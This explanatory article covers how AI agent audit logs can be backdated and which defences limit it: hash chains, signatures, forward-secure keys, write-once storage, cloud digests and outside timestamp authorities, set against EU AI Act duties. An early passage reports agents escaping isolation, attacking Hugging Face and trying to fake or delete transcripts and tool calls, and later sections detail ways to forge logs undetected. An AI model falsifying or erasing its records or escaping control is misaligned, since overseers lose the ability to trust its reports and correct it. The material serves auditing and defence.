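# Backdating in AI agent audit trails and how timestamps and transparency logs limit it

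## What an AI agent's record is and why its dates matter

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching files, sending messages or changing a database, and carries them out with little or no human help at each step. Most agents leave an audit trail, a stored record of the messages, actions, results and approvals in a run, each with a date and time. Auditors, courts and regulators use this record to find out what an agent did and when. Backdating means creating or changing an entry and giving it a date earlier than when that was done. Little prevents this when the organisation that runs the agent also writes, dates and stores the record, as is usual. The defences come mostly from older fields and include outside services that sign the time they received a document's fingerprint, and append-only public lists that other people can check.

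### A short run

A language model by itself only generates text. The program around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and the values to pass to it. The harness reads the call, checks whether a person has to approve it, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then makes another call or writes a final answer. Since all these messages pass through the harness, it is the natural place to write the record. The harness also supplies the dates, normally by reading the clock of the computer it runs on.

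Take an invented bank that uses an agent to maintain customer accounts. On 10 March 2026 a clerk asks the agent to raise a customer's credit limit from €5,000 to €20,000. Bank policy requires a supervisor to approve any increase of that size. The harness writes four entries:

| Entry | Time | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 | Request | Clerk asks for a limit of €20,000 for customer 4471 |
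| 2 | 14:05:47 | Approval | Supervisor approves the change |
| 3 | 14:05:49 | Tool call | Database update: customer 4471, limit 20,000 |
| 4 | 14:05:50 | Result | Database confirms one changed row |

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) would require eleven fields in every entry of an agent's record, including the timestamp, identifiers for the agent and the session, the kind of action and its outcome. It is an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind many of the internet's technical standards.

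The bank is the operator, meaning it runs the agent and keeps the record. The vendor supplied the agent, its harness or its hosting. A bank that built its own agent would be both operator and vendor. A verifier is anyone who later checks the record, such as an auditor, the customer, a court or a regulator. The verifier was not there on 10 March and mostly sees what the bank hands over. The bank may have a strong interest in what the record shows, and so may the vendor if its harness changed the limit without waiting for the supervisor.

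The agent itself may also try to falsify the record. In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, Brömme (2026) cites the investigation of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models got around their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, found roughly 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. They also documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence, and limited successful demonstrations of faking tool calls. Brömme mentions no faked dates, but an agent that can edit an entry can presumably also change the entry's date.

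### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula, such as SHA-256, computes from a file of any ordinary size. A SHA-256 hash is usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change to the input gives an unrelated one. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second input with the same hash.

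Suppose the bank sends its auditor the hash of entry 2 on the evening of 10 March. A year later, the bank hands over the entry itself and the auditor computes its hash. If the two hashes match, the entry is byte for byte the one that existed that evening. The bank disclosed nothing about its customer in March because it sent only the hash. But the comparison works only because the auditor held a copy of the hash that the bank could not change. If the bank had kept the only copy, an employee could have rewritten the entry and replaced the hash to match.

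A hash also depends on an entry's exact bytes, so two programs that write the same fields in a different order produce different hashes. Sharif's format therefore converts each entry to a standard byte sequence before hashing it. To keep personal data out of the log, the format also stores a hash of a tool call's parameters instead of the parameters themselves. In the bank's case, a verifier would see that the agent called a database tool, but would need the original values from the bank to check them against the hash.

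A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer has two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it gives out. To sign an entry, the signer's software hashes the entry and combines the hash with the private key. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature matches the entry and the key. If someone changes an amount in the entry from 20,000 to 8,000, the check fails.

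A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed these exact bytes, which include the date. Whoever holds the key can sign an entry today with a date from last March, and the signature will still be valid. Linking the entries in a hash chain does not by itself stop the operator from rebuilding the whole list.

### Disputes that turn on a date

In the bank's record, the approval comes two seconds before the change. Suppose the harness actually changed the limit at 14:05:49 without approval, and the supervisor noticed at 16:30 and approved it then. Recording the approval at 14:05:47 instead of 16:30 makes a breach of policy look like compliance. The database may keep its own log of when the limit changed, but there may be no record outside the harness of when the supervisor approved it. According to Brömme, an auditor should be able to test, among other things, whether a human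 approval preceded a high-impact action and whether the parameters of the executed call match the ones the person approved.

Other disputes concern when a company learned of an incident, because reporting deadlines depend on it. Brömme gives two European examples besides the AI Act. The NIS2 directive on network security requires essential and important organisations to send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has set manufacturers the same two deadlines for reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents in their products. A company that reported late gains by recording that it learned of the incident later than it did, which is the reverse of backdating. Backdating also helps it, by making it seem to have opened an investigation, warned customers or switched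 the agent off sooner than it did.

A verifier may also doubt that the log was written as events happened. A log written in one afternoon before an audit can look just like one that a harness wrote over six months. The difference matters because someone writing afterwards knows how things turned out and can guess what the auditor will ask. Sharif's draft forbids backdated timestamps, but the only date check it prescribes is that timestamps never decrease from one entry to the next, and a log forged in an afternoon would pass it.

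### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these records compulsory. Its logging duties cover only "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those used for purposes listed in Annex III and those tied to products under the safety laws in Annex I. The duties fall on "deployers", roughly the operators, and "providers", roughly the vendors. *Article 26*, the Future of Life Institute's annotated copy of that part of the Act, includes a definition of "provider" that also covers an organisation that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name. A bank that built its own agent could therefore be both provider and deployer.

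The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the basic logging rule, that high-risk systems "shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use. The article prescribes specific log contents only for certain biometric identification systems, and it mentions dates only there, requiring the start and end of each use. For other systems, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*, the provider should work out what data to log from its risk assessment and the system's purpose, and a draft standard, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, is to give concrete guidance. Article 12 does not require logging to conform to recognised standards, although Sharif's draft attributes that requirement to Article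 12(2).

Providers must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months, under the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* page shows the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, particularly data protection law, can change the period. Both duties cover only logs under the organisation's control, so a bank whose vendor hosts the harness may have few logs to keep.

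Providers must report serious incidents by set deadlines. Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* defines these incidents as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due within 15 days at most, counted from when the provider, or in some cases the deployer, learned of the incident. The limit falls to 10 days when someone has died, and to two days for disrupted critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

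A provider that became aware on 1 March and reported on 20 March is four days late. If its records date that awareness to 6 March, the report appears to be on time. The deployer's awareness can also count, so a vendor may have to rely on the bank's records, rather than its own, to show when the bank knew.

None of these four articles requires tamper evidence or a timestamp from a source outside the company's control, though a separate EU regulation gives legal weight to certain outside timestamps. A provider could apparently satisfy the wording of Article 12 with an ordinary text file dated by its own server. Article 73 comes closest to a preservation rule. It bars a provider investigating an incident from altering the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes unless it has first informed the authorities, but it does not mention the log.

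The Act relies more on powers and penalties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, strengthened these for the AI Office. This EU body supervises, with some exceptions, AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office can seal these companies' records during an inspection, order them to retain data and documents, and fine them for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. These powers may well deter backdating, but they don't give an inspector a way to detect it in an internally consistent log.

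The Omnibus also postponed most of the high-risk regime because standards and national authorities were late. Articles 12, 19 and 26 now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Documents from before July 2026, including Sharif's, still give August 2026. The Act will apply to high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design changes significantly after those dates, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

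Article 73 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not list. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the remaining provisions took effect on 2 August 2026, so Article 73 has formally applied since then. But it binds providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define "high-risk" are among those postponed, so its practical effect before December 2027 is doubtful.

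### Three separate questions

A hash can show whether someone has changed the record. Suppose the supervisor approved a limit of €8,000, and next January somebody edits entry 2 to read €20,000. The edited entry will no longer match a hash of the original that was stored where the bank can't alter it.

Suppose the supervisor approved the change only at 16:30, and the bank then wrote entry 2 with the time 14:05:47. Nobody has changed the entry since, so a hash taken that evening will still match and won't reveal the false time. To catch this, a verifier needs outside proof of when the entry first existed. If the bank must send every entry's hash to an outside party within five minutes, a hash that arrives after 16:30 for an approval dated 14:05:47 is more than two hours late.

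A record can be unaltered and correctly dated but still be false or incomplete. Suppose a fault in the harness produces the entry "Supervisor approves the change" at 14:05:47 when nobody has pressed the button, and the hash reaches the outsider a second later. The entry's date is right, but the approval never happened. The harness might also have changed a second customer's limit without recording it. Brömme likewise notes that a hash lodged outside shows that data existed in a particular form by a particular time, but that a compromised logging system could suppress the real exchange and lodge a harmless substitute. Detecting a false or missing entry requires another account of the run, such as the database's own log or the supervisor's memory.

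## How records are backdated, and what hash chains and signatures miss

Someone who wants a false date in the bank's record can write the whole record late, insert an entry, rewrite one, delete entries from the end, or set back the clock that supplies the dates. These methods require different kinds of access, so the agent, the bank's staff, the vendor's staff and an outside intruder do not all have the same options.

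### Five forms of backdating

Writing the whole record after the fact requires the least access. Suppose the harness kept no record on 10 March and an auditor asks for one the following January. An employee can look up the customer number and the new limit in the database, make up plausible times and type four entries. The bank only needs to control which file the auditor receives, and it already does because it operates the system. A vendor's staff can do the same if the vendor hosts the harness and supplies the logs. An agent or an intruder would first have to put the invented file where the bank keeps the real ones.

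Inserting an approval requires write access to the stored record. In this example, the harness recorded the request, the database update and the result, and somebody later inserted "14:05:47 Supervisor approves the change" between the request and the update. The bank's system administrators normally have this access, and so do the staff of a vendor that hosts the record. An intruder can get it by taking over an administrator's account.

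An agent may also be able to edit the log. Some agents run commands on the same machine as the harness and with the same user rights, so a tool for editing files can edit the log too. The operator can prevent this by storing the log under another account or on another machine. The attempts to edit transcripts in the 2026 OpenAI incident suggest that this precaution is worth taking.

Rewriting an entry takes the same access. Somebody could change the time on the supervisor's real approval from 16:30 to 14:05:47. Raising the approved amount the next January is also backdating, because the new figure has a March timestamp.

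Truncation means cutting entries off the end of a record, which anyone who can rewrite the file can usually do. Suppose the agent carried on after 14:05:50 and raised the limits of six more customers without being asked. Deleting those entries leaves a record that stops at a harmless point. The deletion doesn't falsify any dates itself, but it lets someone add a new ending, such as an entry in which the supervisor closes the session at 14:06.

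An administrator can backdate a record without altering the stored record or the harness by setting back the computer's clock. The administrator sets it to 14:05 on 10 March, has the supervisor press the approval button and then restores the right time. The harness reads the clock as usual and records the false time. This requires administrator rights on the machine that runs the harness, or control of the server that sets its time. Administrators at whichever company runs the machine, the bank or the vendor, have those rights. An intruder may gain them, and an agent has them only if the operator was careless. A vendor that does not run the machine could get the same result by shipping a version of the harness that writes false times.

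### A chain of four entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The rule is

h(i) = H(entry(i), h(i−1))

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256, entry(i) is the content of entry number i, including its date, and h(i−1) is the hash of the entry before. The first entry has no predecessor, so the harness uses a fixed value for h(0), often a row of zeros.

Suppose the supervisor approved only €8,000 and the harness set the limit to €20,000 anyway. With made-up hashes of four characters, the honest record looks like this:

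| Entry | Content | Hash of the entry before | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10 Clerk asks for €20,000 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:05:47 Supervisor approves €8,000 | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 14:05:49 Database update, limit 20,000 | a94b | 03d8 |
| 4 | 14:05:50 Database confirms one changed row | 03d8 | e5f2 |

A verifier starts at entry 1, recomputes each hash and compares it with the copy in the next entry. In January somebody changes the approval to €20,000. The hash of entry 2 becomes 6b70, but entry 3 still contains a94b, so the check fails there.

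The forger can put 6b70 into entry 3, but that changes entry 3's hash to d215, while entry 4 still contains the old hash, 03d8. The forger can then replace 03d8 with d215, which changes entry 4's hash from e5f2 to 91ca. Entry 4 is the newest entry, so every link matches again. The only remaining trace is that its hash, called the chain head, is now 91ca instead of e5f2. Only someone who received e5f2 before January and kept it out of the forger's reach can detect the change.

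Forging a longer record takes little extra time. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a measured time of about 48 microseconds to write each chained entry. At that speed, a forger could write a million entries in less than a minute.

Without an outside copy of the chain head, all five forms of backdating can pass:

| Form | What the forger does to the chain | Check of the chain alone |
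|---|---|---|
| Writing the whole record late | Builds a new chain from entry 1 | Passes |
| Inserting an approval | Recomputes every entry after it | Passes |
| Rewriting an entry | Recomputes that entry and all later ones | Passes |
| Cutting off the end | Nothing | Passes |
| Setting back the clock | Nothing, since the harness builds the chain as usual | Passes |

Someone can truncate a log without recomputing any hashes, because no hash depends on later entries. Entries 1 and 2 form a valid chain whether or not entries 3 and 4 ever existed.

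Setting the clock back is a poor way to backdate a single late approval. The harness adds new entries at the end, so an approval written at 16:30 but stamped 14:05:47 would appear after the database's confirmation, stamped 14:05:50. A check of the rule in Sharif's draft that timestamps may never decrease would catch this. The forger could avoid the problem by setting the clock back and repeating the whole run as a new session, but the database's own log might then reveal the real time.

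A chain still exposes accidental damage and careless edits, but its main use is to reduce protecting a whole record to protecting one hash. An auditor who holds e5f2 can use it to check all four entries.

### The session dated 1 January 2020

In June 2026 the software developer Sahir tried backdating records in his own product, Sasana, an open-source library that writes audit records of AI sessions and includes a program to check them. *Your tamper-evident log can still be backdated. Here's what closes that* describes the test, which used a session with three entries: a start, one call to a language model and an end. All three were dated 1 January 2020, although the whole chain was created in 2026. The program reported the session as intact, with no errors, and its checks of the hash chain, structure and completeness all passed.

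The dates were implausible because all three entries were stamped exactly midnight, to the microsecond, and no model can start, answer and finish in an instant. The program evidently had no rule against this, and a more careful forger would have spread the times out. The test was tiny and came from the tool's own maker, but one example is enough to show that such a record can pass.

The program did attach the label "non-authoritative evidence", which it uses for records that rest on the operator's word. A genuine session from 2020 would presumably have received the same label if nobody outside had confirmed its date, so a verifier who sees the label has reason to be cautious but can't use it to tell a genuine session from a backdated one. Sahir adds that an operator can throw a log away and create another before anyone looks, and the new chain will be just as valid. He also reads Article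 12 of the AI Act as requiring outside confirmation of dates, which goes further than the article's wording.

### What signatures add

An operator can have the harness sign every entry, or every chain hash, with a private key. A forger who can write to the file but does not have the key then cannot sign the new hashes that a changed entry would require. This stops an agent that can edit the log but not read the key, as well as an intruder who reaches only the storage server.

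Signing does not stop the bank from backdating records, because the bank's harness holds the key. Signatures also don't reveal truncation, since those on the remaining entries stay valid, or a false clock, since the harness signs whatever time it reads. *Recommendation for Digital Signature Timeliness* (Barker, 2009), guidance for US federal agencies, warns against relying on a signing time unless there is separate reason to trust it. That warning still holds, although NIST, the US standards institute that published the guidance, has since withdrawn it (NIST, 2025).

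Giving the supervisor her own key would help with one form of backdating. If she keeps it on a card that the bank's administrators cannot copy, they can no longer insert an approval without her. Her signature is then good evidence that she approved the change, but poor evidence of when, because she can still approve it at 16:30 and sign a statement with the time 14:05:47. She may well want to do this if the late approval was her own mistake.

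### Replacing and erasing the key

If the signing key is stored on the harness's machine, an intruder who takes over the machine in August can also use the key to sign new versions of everything since March. Forward-secure logging limits this by replacing the key after every entry and erasing the old one. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit 1997 work by Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining forward security for audit logs.

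The best-known design comes from Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*. They had set out the details a year earlier in a conference paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*. The design uses a message authentication code, a short tag that a program computes from data and a secret key. It differs from a signature in that whoever checks the tag needs the same secret key. In the bank's case it would work like this, leaving out the encryption of the entries:

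1. Before the run, the harness's machine creates a random key A(1) and sends a copy to a trusted machine somewhere else.
2. The harness writes entry 1, computes its chain hash h(1), and computes a tag from A(1) and h(1).
3. It computes the next key, A(2) = H(A(1)), and erases A(1).
4. It does the same for entries 2, 3 and 4, and afterwards holds only A(5).

An intruder who breaks in at 15:00 finds A(5). To replace the approval in entry 2, the intruder needs a tag made with A(2), but nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards from A(5) to A(2). The trusted machine starts from A(1), runs the hash function forwards to recompute the four keys, and finds that the tag on the forged entry is wrong.

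The protection covers only entries the harness wrote before the break-in. After that, the intruder has the current key and can write any entry with any date. Schneier and Kelsey accept this limit. They give the example of an attacker who breaks in without leaving a trace and, hours later, writes entries about an attack that never happened, which would lead an investigator to date the break-in too late. An intruder who arrives after the harness has written a tag but before it has erased the key can also forge that one entry.

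Ma and Tsudik found two further weaknesses. One is truncation. An intruder most wants to remove the newest entries, written just before the break-in, and if the trusted machine has no expected entry count, it cannot detect the removal. The original design protects only logs that have been properly closed, so a log that runs for months without closing lacks this protection. To close a log, the logging machine writes a closing entry and erases the last key, so an intruder who arrives later cannot shorten the log and produce a valid closing entry at an earlier point.

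The other weakness is in how an auditor checks a log before the trusted machine has received it. In the original procedure, the auditor checks the chain hashes and sends only the newest hash and its tag to the trusted machine. This can miss changes to earlier entries, although Schneier and Kelsey reasoned that a correct tag on one chain hash authenticates every entry before it. Suppose an intruder breaks in just before entry 4, finds A(4), changes entry 2, and recomputes the hashes of entries 2 and 3 but leaves their old tags in place. Entry 4 then gets a correct tag over the altered chain. The newest tag passes, so the auditor accepts the record. The tags on entries 2 and 3 are wrong, but nobody notices until someone checks every tag separately.

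In Ma and Tsudik's scheme, the machine combines each new entry's tag into a single running tag and erases the individual tags. An intruder who deletes the last few entries cannot remove their contribution from the running tag, so the shortened record no longer matches it.

### Keys tied to the time of day

In Schneier and Kelsey's design, the key changes with each log entry rather than at set times, and the date in an entry is whatever the machine's clock supplied. The logging program journald, which almost all modern Linux distributions install by default, has an optional sealing feature that ties each key to a fixed period of real time. This should make it better at catching false dates.

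Dörre and Ottenhues, in *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, illustrate forward secure sealing with 15-minute periods. One key seals the messages from 8:00 to 8:15, the next key seals those from 8:15 to 8:30, and journald destroys each key after use. An intruder who breaks in at 8:35 finds the key for 8:30 to 8:45 and can derive all later ones. The intruder can therefore change messages from 8:32, but forging one from 8:04 would require a key that journald has already destroyed.

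Dörre and Ottenhues found that an intruder could backdate messages in journald's sealed logs because its checking tool did not test whether an old message carried a seal from a much newer key. The intruder could invent messages for any past time, seal them with a current key and pass the check. This flaw had existed since journald introduced sealing in 2012. A second flaw allowed truncation, because the tool did not check for gaps between sealed periods. A third let an intruder hide chosen messages from anyone who displayed the log with filters. Version 255 of systemd, the software package that includes journald, fixed the first two flaws.

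The errors were in the program that checked the log, not in the cryptography. A passing result therefore shows only that the log met the conditions the program tests. The session dated 2020 passed for a similar reason.

Tying keys to the clock also causes trouble when the clock is wrong. A developer asked about a device that starts with a default time and gets the correct time a little later. In *Tempering the Logging Data when Knowing the Verification Key / Time Synchronization*, systemd's creator, Poettering (2021), replied that a jump forwards is harmless because journald derives as many new keys as it needs. A jump backwards is a problem because the key for the earlier time is probably gone and can't be derived from a newer one. He suggested waiting for the correct time before writing the log to disk.

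The same obstacle would hinder an administrator who sets back the clock on a machine that is already sealing its log, but not one who sets a fresh machine's clock to last March before creating its first key.

### An operator who kept the first key

All these designs depend on the machine erasing its old keys. Schneier and Kelsey call the logging machine "untrusted", but they mean a machine that is probably honest now and that an attacker may take over later. If the bank is the forger, it controls the machine from the start. It can copy A(1) before the run begins, and in January it can derive A(2), A(3) and A(4) from the copy, rewrite the approval and compute correct tags for the whole record. The trusted machine will accept these tags because an honest machine would have produced the same ones for those entries.

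The bank can't prove that it kept no copy of an erased key, because erasure leaves nothing for a verifier to inspect. With journald, it wouldn't need a secret copy, because the administrator who sets up sealing receives a verification key to store on a separate system, and anyone who has that key can forge old seals. When the same developer asked what would happen if an attacker knew the verification key, Poettering answered that "all bets are off". Sealing therefore protects an administrator against intruders but gives outsiders no protection against the administrator.

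Changing who creates or holds the keys does not help much. Schneier and Kelsey allow the trusted machine to create A(1) and send it to the bank, but the bank could read the key when it arrives. To guard against a verifier who forges records, Ma and Tsudik's scheme keeps two running tags with different first keys and gives the verifier only one of the keys, but the bank's machine still starts out with both. Versions with public-key signatures let anyone check the log without being able to forge it, but the bank would still create the first private key.

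Hardware that the operator cannot open would make backdating harder. One of Schneier and Kelsey's examples is an electronic wallet, such as a smart card, whose holder is not supposed to know the secrets inside. They expected its casing to keep out most attackers, though not all. A bank that runs a harness on its own ordinary server can get at the secrets there much more easily than the holder of such a card can.

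An independent trusted machine lets the verifier check when a log was opened. If the auditor runs it and notes when A(1) arrives, the bank cannot open a log in January and pretend that it opened in March. But if the log opens on 1 March and the auditor receives the entries on 31 August, the bank has six months to rewrite them. Schneier and Kelsey write that if a reliable connection is always available, the logging machine can send each entry to the trusted machine as it writes it. This is usually possible for an agent on an ordinary server with an internet connection, which removes much of the reason for the more elaborate scheme.

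They also call their technique "strictly more powerful" than periodically sending log entries to a trusted time-stamping server, because it lets the owner disclose selected entries and withstands some interference with the connection. That comparison is fair for a machine that an intruder may take over. Against an operator who kept the first key, however, the time-stamping server is the stronger protection, because a hash already stored on someone else's server limits later rewriting no matter who holds the keys.

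Schneier and Kelsey propose something close to this as an extension, in which two logging machines exchange their chain heads from time to time. The first sends its head and its current time. The second checks that the time is roughly right, writes both into its own log and sends back its own head, which the first records. After that, neither can rewrite its earlier entries without contradicting the other's log. This is a real obstacle for the bank if the second machine belongs to a different company, but a bank that owns both machines can rewrite both logs.

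### Write-once storage

No cryptographic method can prevent someone from deleting a record. As Schneier and Kelsey note, preventing deletion requires a medium that accepts data only once, such as a writable CD or a paper printout. Cloud companies now offer the same protection as a setting. For example, Object Lock in Amazon's S3 storage service keeps customers from deleting or overwriting a stored file, either for a period they choose or indefinitely.

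The strength of this protection depends on the mode. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, in compliance mode no user can delete a locked object or shorten its lock period, not even the user with full control of the account. The only way to delete the object early is to delete the whole account. In governance mode, staff with a special permission can still delete objects or change the lock. The web console adds the required override instruction to their requests by default, so they can delete a locked object there about as easily as any other. A verifier who is told that the bank keeps its agent records in "write-once storage" should ask which mode it uses and who has the permission.

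In either mode, the bank decides what to store and when. If it writes a false record in January and stores it under a ten-year lock, the lock protects the false record for ten years. The bank can also change any record before uploading it.

The lock also covers only one version of an object. The bank can upload a second version under the same name, which leaves the original locked but no longer current. It can also send an ordinary delete request, and S3 will return a success message and add a delete marker as the current version. In both cases the original still exists, but a verifier who requests only the current version will not see it, so the verifier needs the full list of versions.

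That list can also help with dates, because S3 gives each version a creation timestamp that comes from AWS and not from the bank's harness. If the record of 10 March has a creation timestamp from the following January, the bank needs to explain the delay. It may say that it uploads old logs in bulk, which is hard to refute unless it had committed to uploading every day. The verifier should also get the timestamp directly from AWS, since the bank could edit a list that it exports.

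### Cloud digest files

AWS CloudTrail leaves fewer decisions to the customer. It records requests that people and programs make to AWS services in a customer's account, and AWS writes the entries. If the customer turns on log file integrity validation, CloudTrail hashes every log file it delivers and issues an hourly digest file listing those hashes. According to AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity*, AWS signs each digest with its own private key, and each digest contains the previous one's signature. The customer can check the resulting hash chain, but only AWS, which holds the key, could recompute it.

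The digests also help detect truncation. CloudTrail issues a signed digest every hour, even if nothing happened, so a missing digest points to deletion rather than inactivity. Ma and Tsudik had considered a similar remedy, writing log entries at a fixed rate, but objected that it wastes computing power and storage when events are irregular. An hourly digest avoids most of that waste.

CloudTrail digest files record both when log files were delivered and when the requests in them happened. AWS's *CloudTrail digest file structure* gives an example of a digest that covers deliveries from 14:01:31 to 15:01:31 and contains events from between 14:42:27 and 14:52:27. If a log file arrives late, its oldest event can be earlier than the start of the digest's hour. Sometimes processing delays keep a log file out of its proper digest. CloudTrail then issues a "backfill" digest, which carries the time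 AWS generated it and belongs to a separate chain, so a verifier can see that the entries were late.

The customer can limit what the chain covers by switching off validation or stopping CloudTrail altogether. In an example from AWS, a customer disables validation from noon on 2 January to noon on 10 January, and no digests are created for the log files delivered in between. AWS's checking tool works backwards from the newest digest and, according to AWS, reports any period it cannot validate. After the gap, the chain restarts with a "starting digest" that doesn't link to an earlier one. Because the digests are kept in the customer's own storage, the customer could perhaps delete all the older ones and present the starting digest as the beginning of the whole log. Locking the digests in compliance mode would prevent that.

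The larger limit for the bank's agent is that CloudTrail records only requests to AWS. It may show that the harness's account sent a particular request at 14:05:49, but not when the supervisor pressed a button in the bank's own software, unless that also sent a request to AWS. The bank could copy CloudTrail's design and issue its own hourly digests of the agent's record, but it would then hold the signing key and could sign digests today that are dated last March.

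## Timestamps issued by an outside authority

The bank can sign false dates because it holds the signing key and sets the clock. With an outside timestamp authority, the bank sends a hash of the record to the authority, which adds the time from its own clock and signs the two together with its own key. A forger who wants a timestamp dated last March now needs the authority's help, its key or an error in its clock.

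### Why an archive is not enough

In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) started from the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages are hard to swap or add to without leaving traces. A digital file has no paper to examine. The simplest substitute is an archive that receives a copy of every document, records the date and keeps the copy for comparison. Haber and Stornetta objected that the archive can read the documents, that long documents take a lot of bandwidth and storage, that the archive may misdate or lose its copy, and that it could agree with a client to claim a false date.

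Hashes and signatures deal with the first three problems. A client that sends only a hash reveals nothing, and if the service returns a signed certificate, the client can check it immediately and the service doesn't have to store anything. Neither measure prevents collusion. The service can easily sign a certificate with a false date, and it has a financial motive to do so for a large customer, such as a bank that pays for thousands of timestamps a day.

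### Linked certificates and random signers

Haber and Stornetta's first remedy links each certificate to its neighbours. If the bank's hash is request number 5001, the service signs a certificate containing that number, the time, the bank's identifier and its hash. The certificate also contains the time, client and hash of request 5000, and a hash that covers the earlier links. When the next request arrives, the service tells the bank which client made it. A verifier who doubts the bank's date can ask that client for certificate 5002, which must contain the bank's hash, and can then go on to 5003 or back to 5000.

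The service cannot issue a certificate in January and backdate it to the previous March, because the clients who made requests just before and after that date already hold certificates that don't mention it. It cannot postdate a certificate either, because the certificate would have to contain requests the service has not yet received. The remaining attack is to invent a chain of certificates longer than any verifier will follow. The scheme also depends on clients keeping their certificates, so Haber and Stornetta offer a version that links each request to the next several, and any of the clients who made those later requests can confirm it.

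The company Surety has used these ideas since 1995, and in 2018 its current hash was appearing in the New York Times, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time stamp a digital document* (2020). Printing the hash makes it much harder to invent a run after the fact, because the forged chain would have to lead to the hash already printed in newspapers that libraries hold.

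The second remedy needs no central service. The client feeds its hash into a public pseudorandom generator, whose output names k members of a large group, and each of them signs the hash with the current time. The client cannot pick friendly signers because the hash determines who they are. A forger can only keep altering the document until its hash happens to name k accomplices. If a fraction ε of the members would cooperate, this takes on average

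(1/ε)^k

attempts. With half the members corrupt and 80 signers, that is about 10^24 attempts. Even with 90% corrupt, 500 signers bring the figure to nearly 10^23. The difficulty is practical, because hundreds of strangers would have to answer promptly each time the bank wanted a timestamp.

### The standard token

The internet standard for timestamps, RFC 3161, requires neither remedy. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, defined a request and a signed reply, called a token, and left clients to judge whether an authority's policies are good enough. The main fields are:

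| Field | Who supplies it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hash, with the name of the hash function | Requester | Identifies the data |
| Nonce, a large random number (optional) | Requester | Ties the reply to this request |
| Time | Authority | When the authority created the token, in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) |
| Accuracy (optional) | Authority | How far the stated time may be off |
| Serial number | Authority | Distinguishes the token from all others the authority issues |
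| Policy | Authority, sometimes at the requester's wish | Names the rules under which the authority works |

The authority checks only that the hash has the right length, so it will stamp a false record as readily as a true one. The token does not identify the requester.

A verifier who receives the record and its token a year later has four things to check:

1. The hash of the record matches the one in the token.
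2. The authority's signature is valid, and its certificate reserves the key for timestamping.
3. The certificate was valid at the stated time, and its issuer has not revoked it for a reason that casts doubt on the token.
4. The policy is acceptable for the purpose.

The bank should check the token when it arrives and compare the nonce with the one in its request. A match shows that the reply is new, rather than an old one replayed by someone on the network.

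The accuracy field matters when two events are close together. If an authority's tokens are accurate to one second, a token for an approval at 14:05:47 and one for a database update at 14:05:49 don't prove which event came first. Adams and colleagues allow a verifier to order two tokens only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies, which is two seconds in this example. An authority can also set a flag to guarantee that the times of all its tokens reflect their order.

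A verifier also needs to know who ran the authority, because one run by the agent's own vendor is a much weaker safeguard than an independent one. The standard lets an organisation run an authority for internal use, and Sigstore's *Timestamps*, which explains how a signing service for software packages uses these authorities, notes that anyone can operate one.

### No later than, and no earlier than

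Suppose the authority stamps the head of the bank's four-entry chain at 14:10:00. The token shows that this hash existed then, within the stated accuracy. Nobody could have computed the hash without the four entries, so they also existed by 14:10, with the same contents and dates they have now. This is a no-later-than bound. A supervisor who approves at 16:30 cannot add an approval dated 14:05:47 to the entries covered by the 14:10 stamp. She can add it to those covered by a 17:00 stamp, which shows only that the entry existed by 17:00.

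The token can also provide a no-earlier-than bound. Nobody without the authority's key could have produced the token's signature before 14:10. If the harness writes the token into the chain as entry 5, the hash of every later entry depends on it, so none of those entries can have existed in its chained form before 14:10. The text of an entry may still be older, because somebody can draft it on Monday and append it on Friday.

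Auditors can use the two bounds together to show that an approval came before an action, which is one of the tests Brömme wants them to be able to make. The harness would first get a token for the supervisor's approval, then put the token's hash into the database update as a reference number. If the database keeps its own log, auditors can see there that the update contained a hash that did not exist until after the approval was on record. The harness would have to wait briefly for the authority before each important action.

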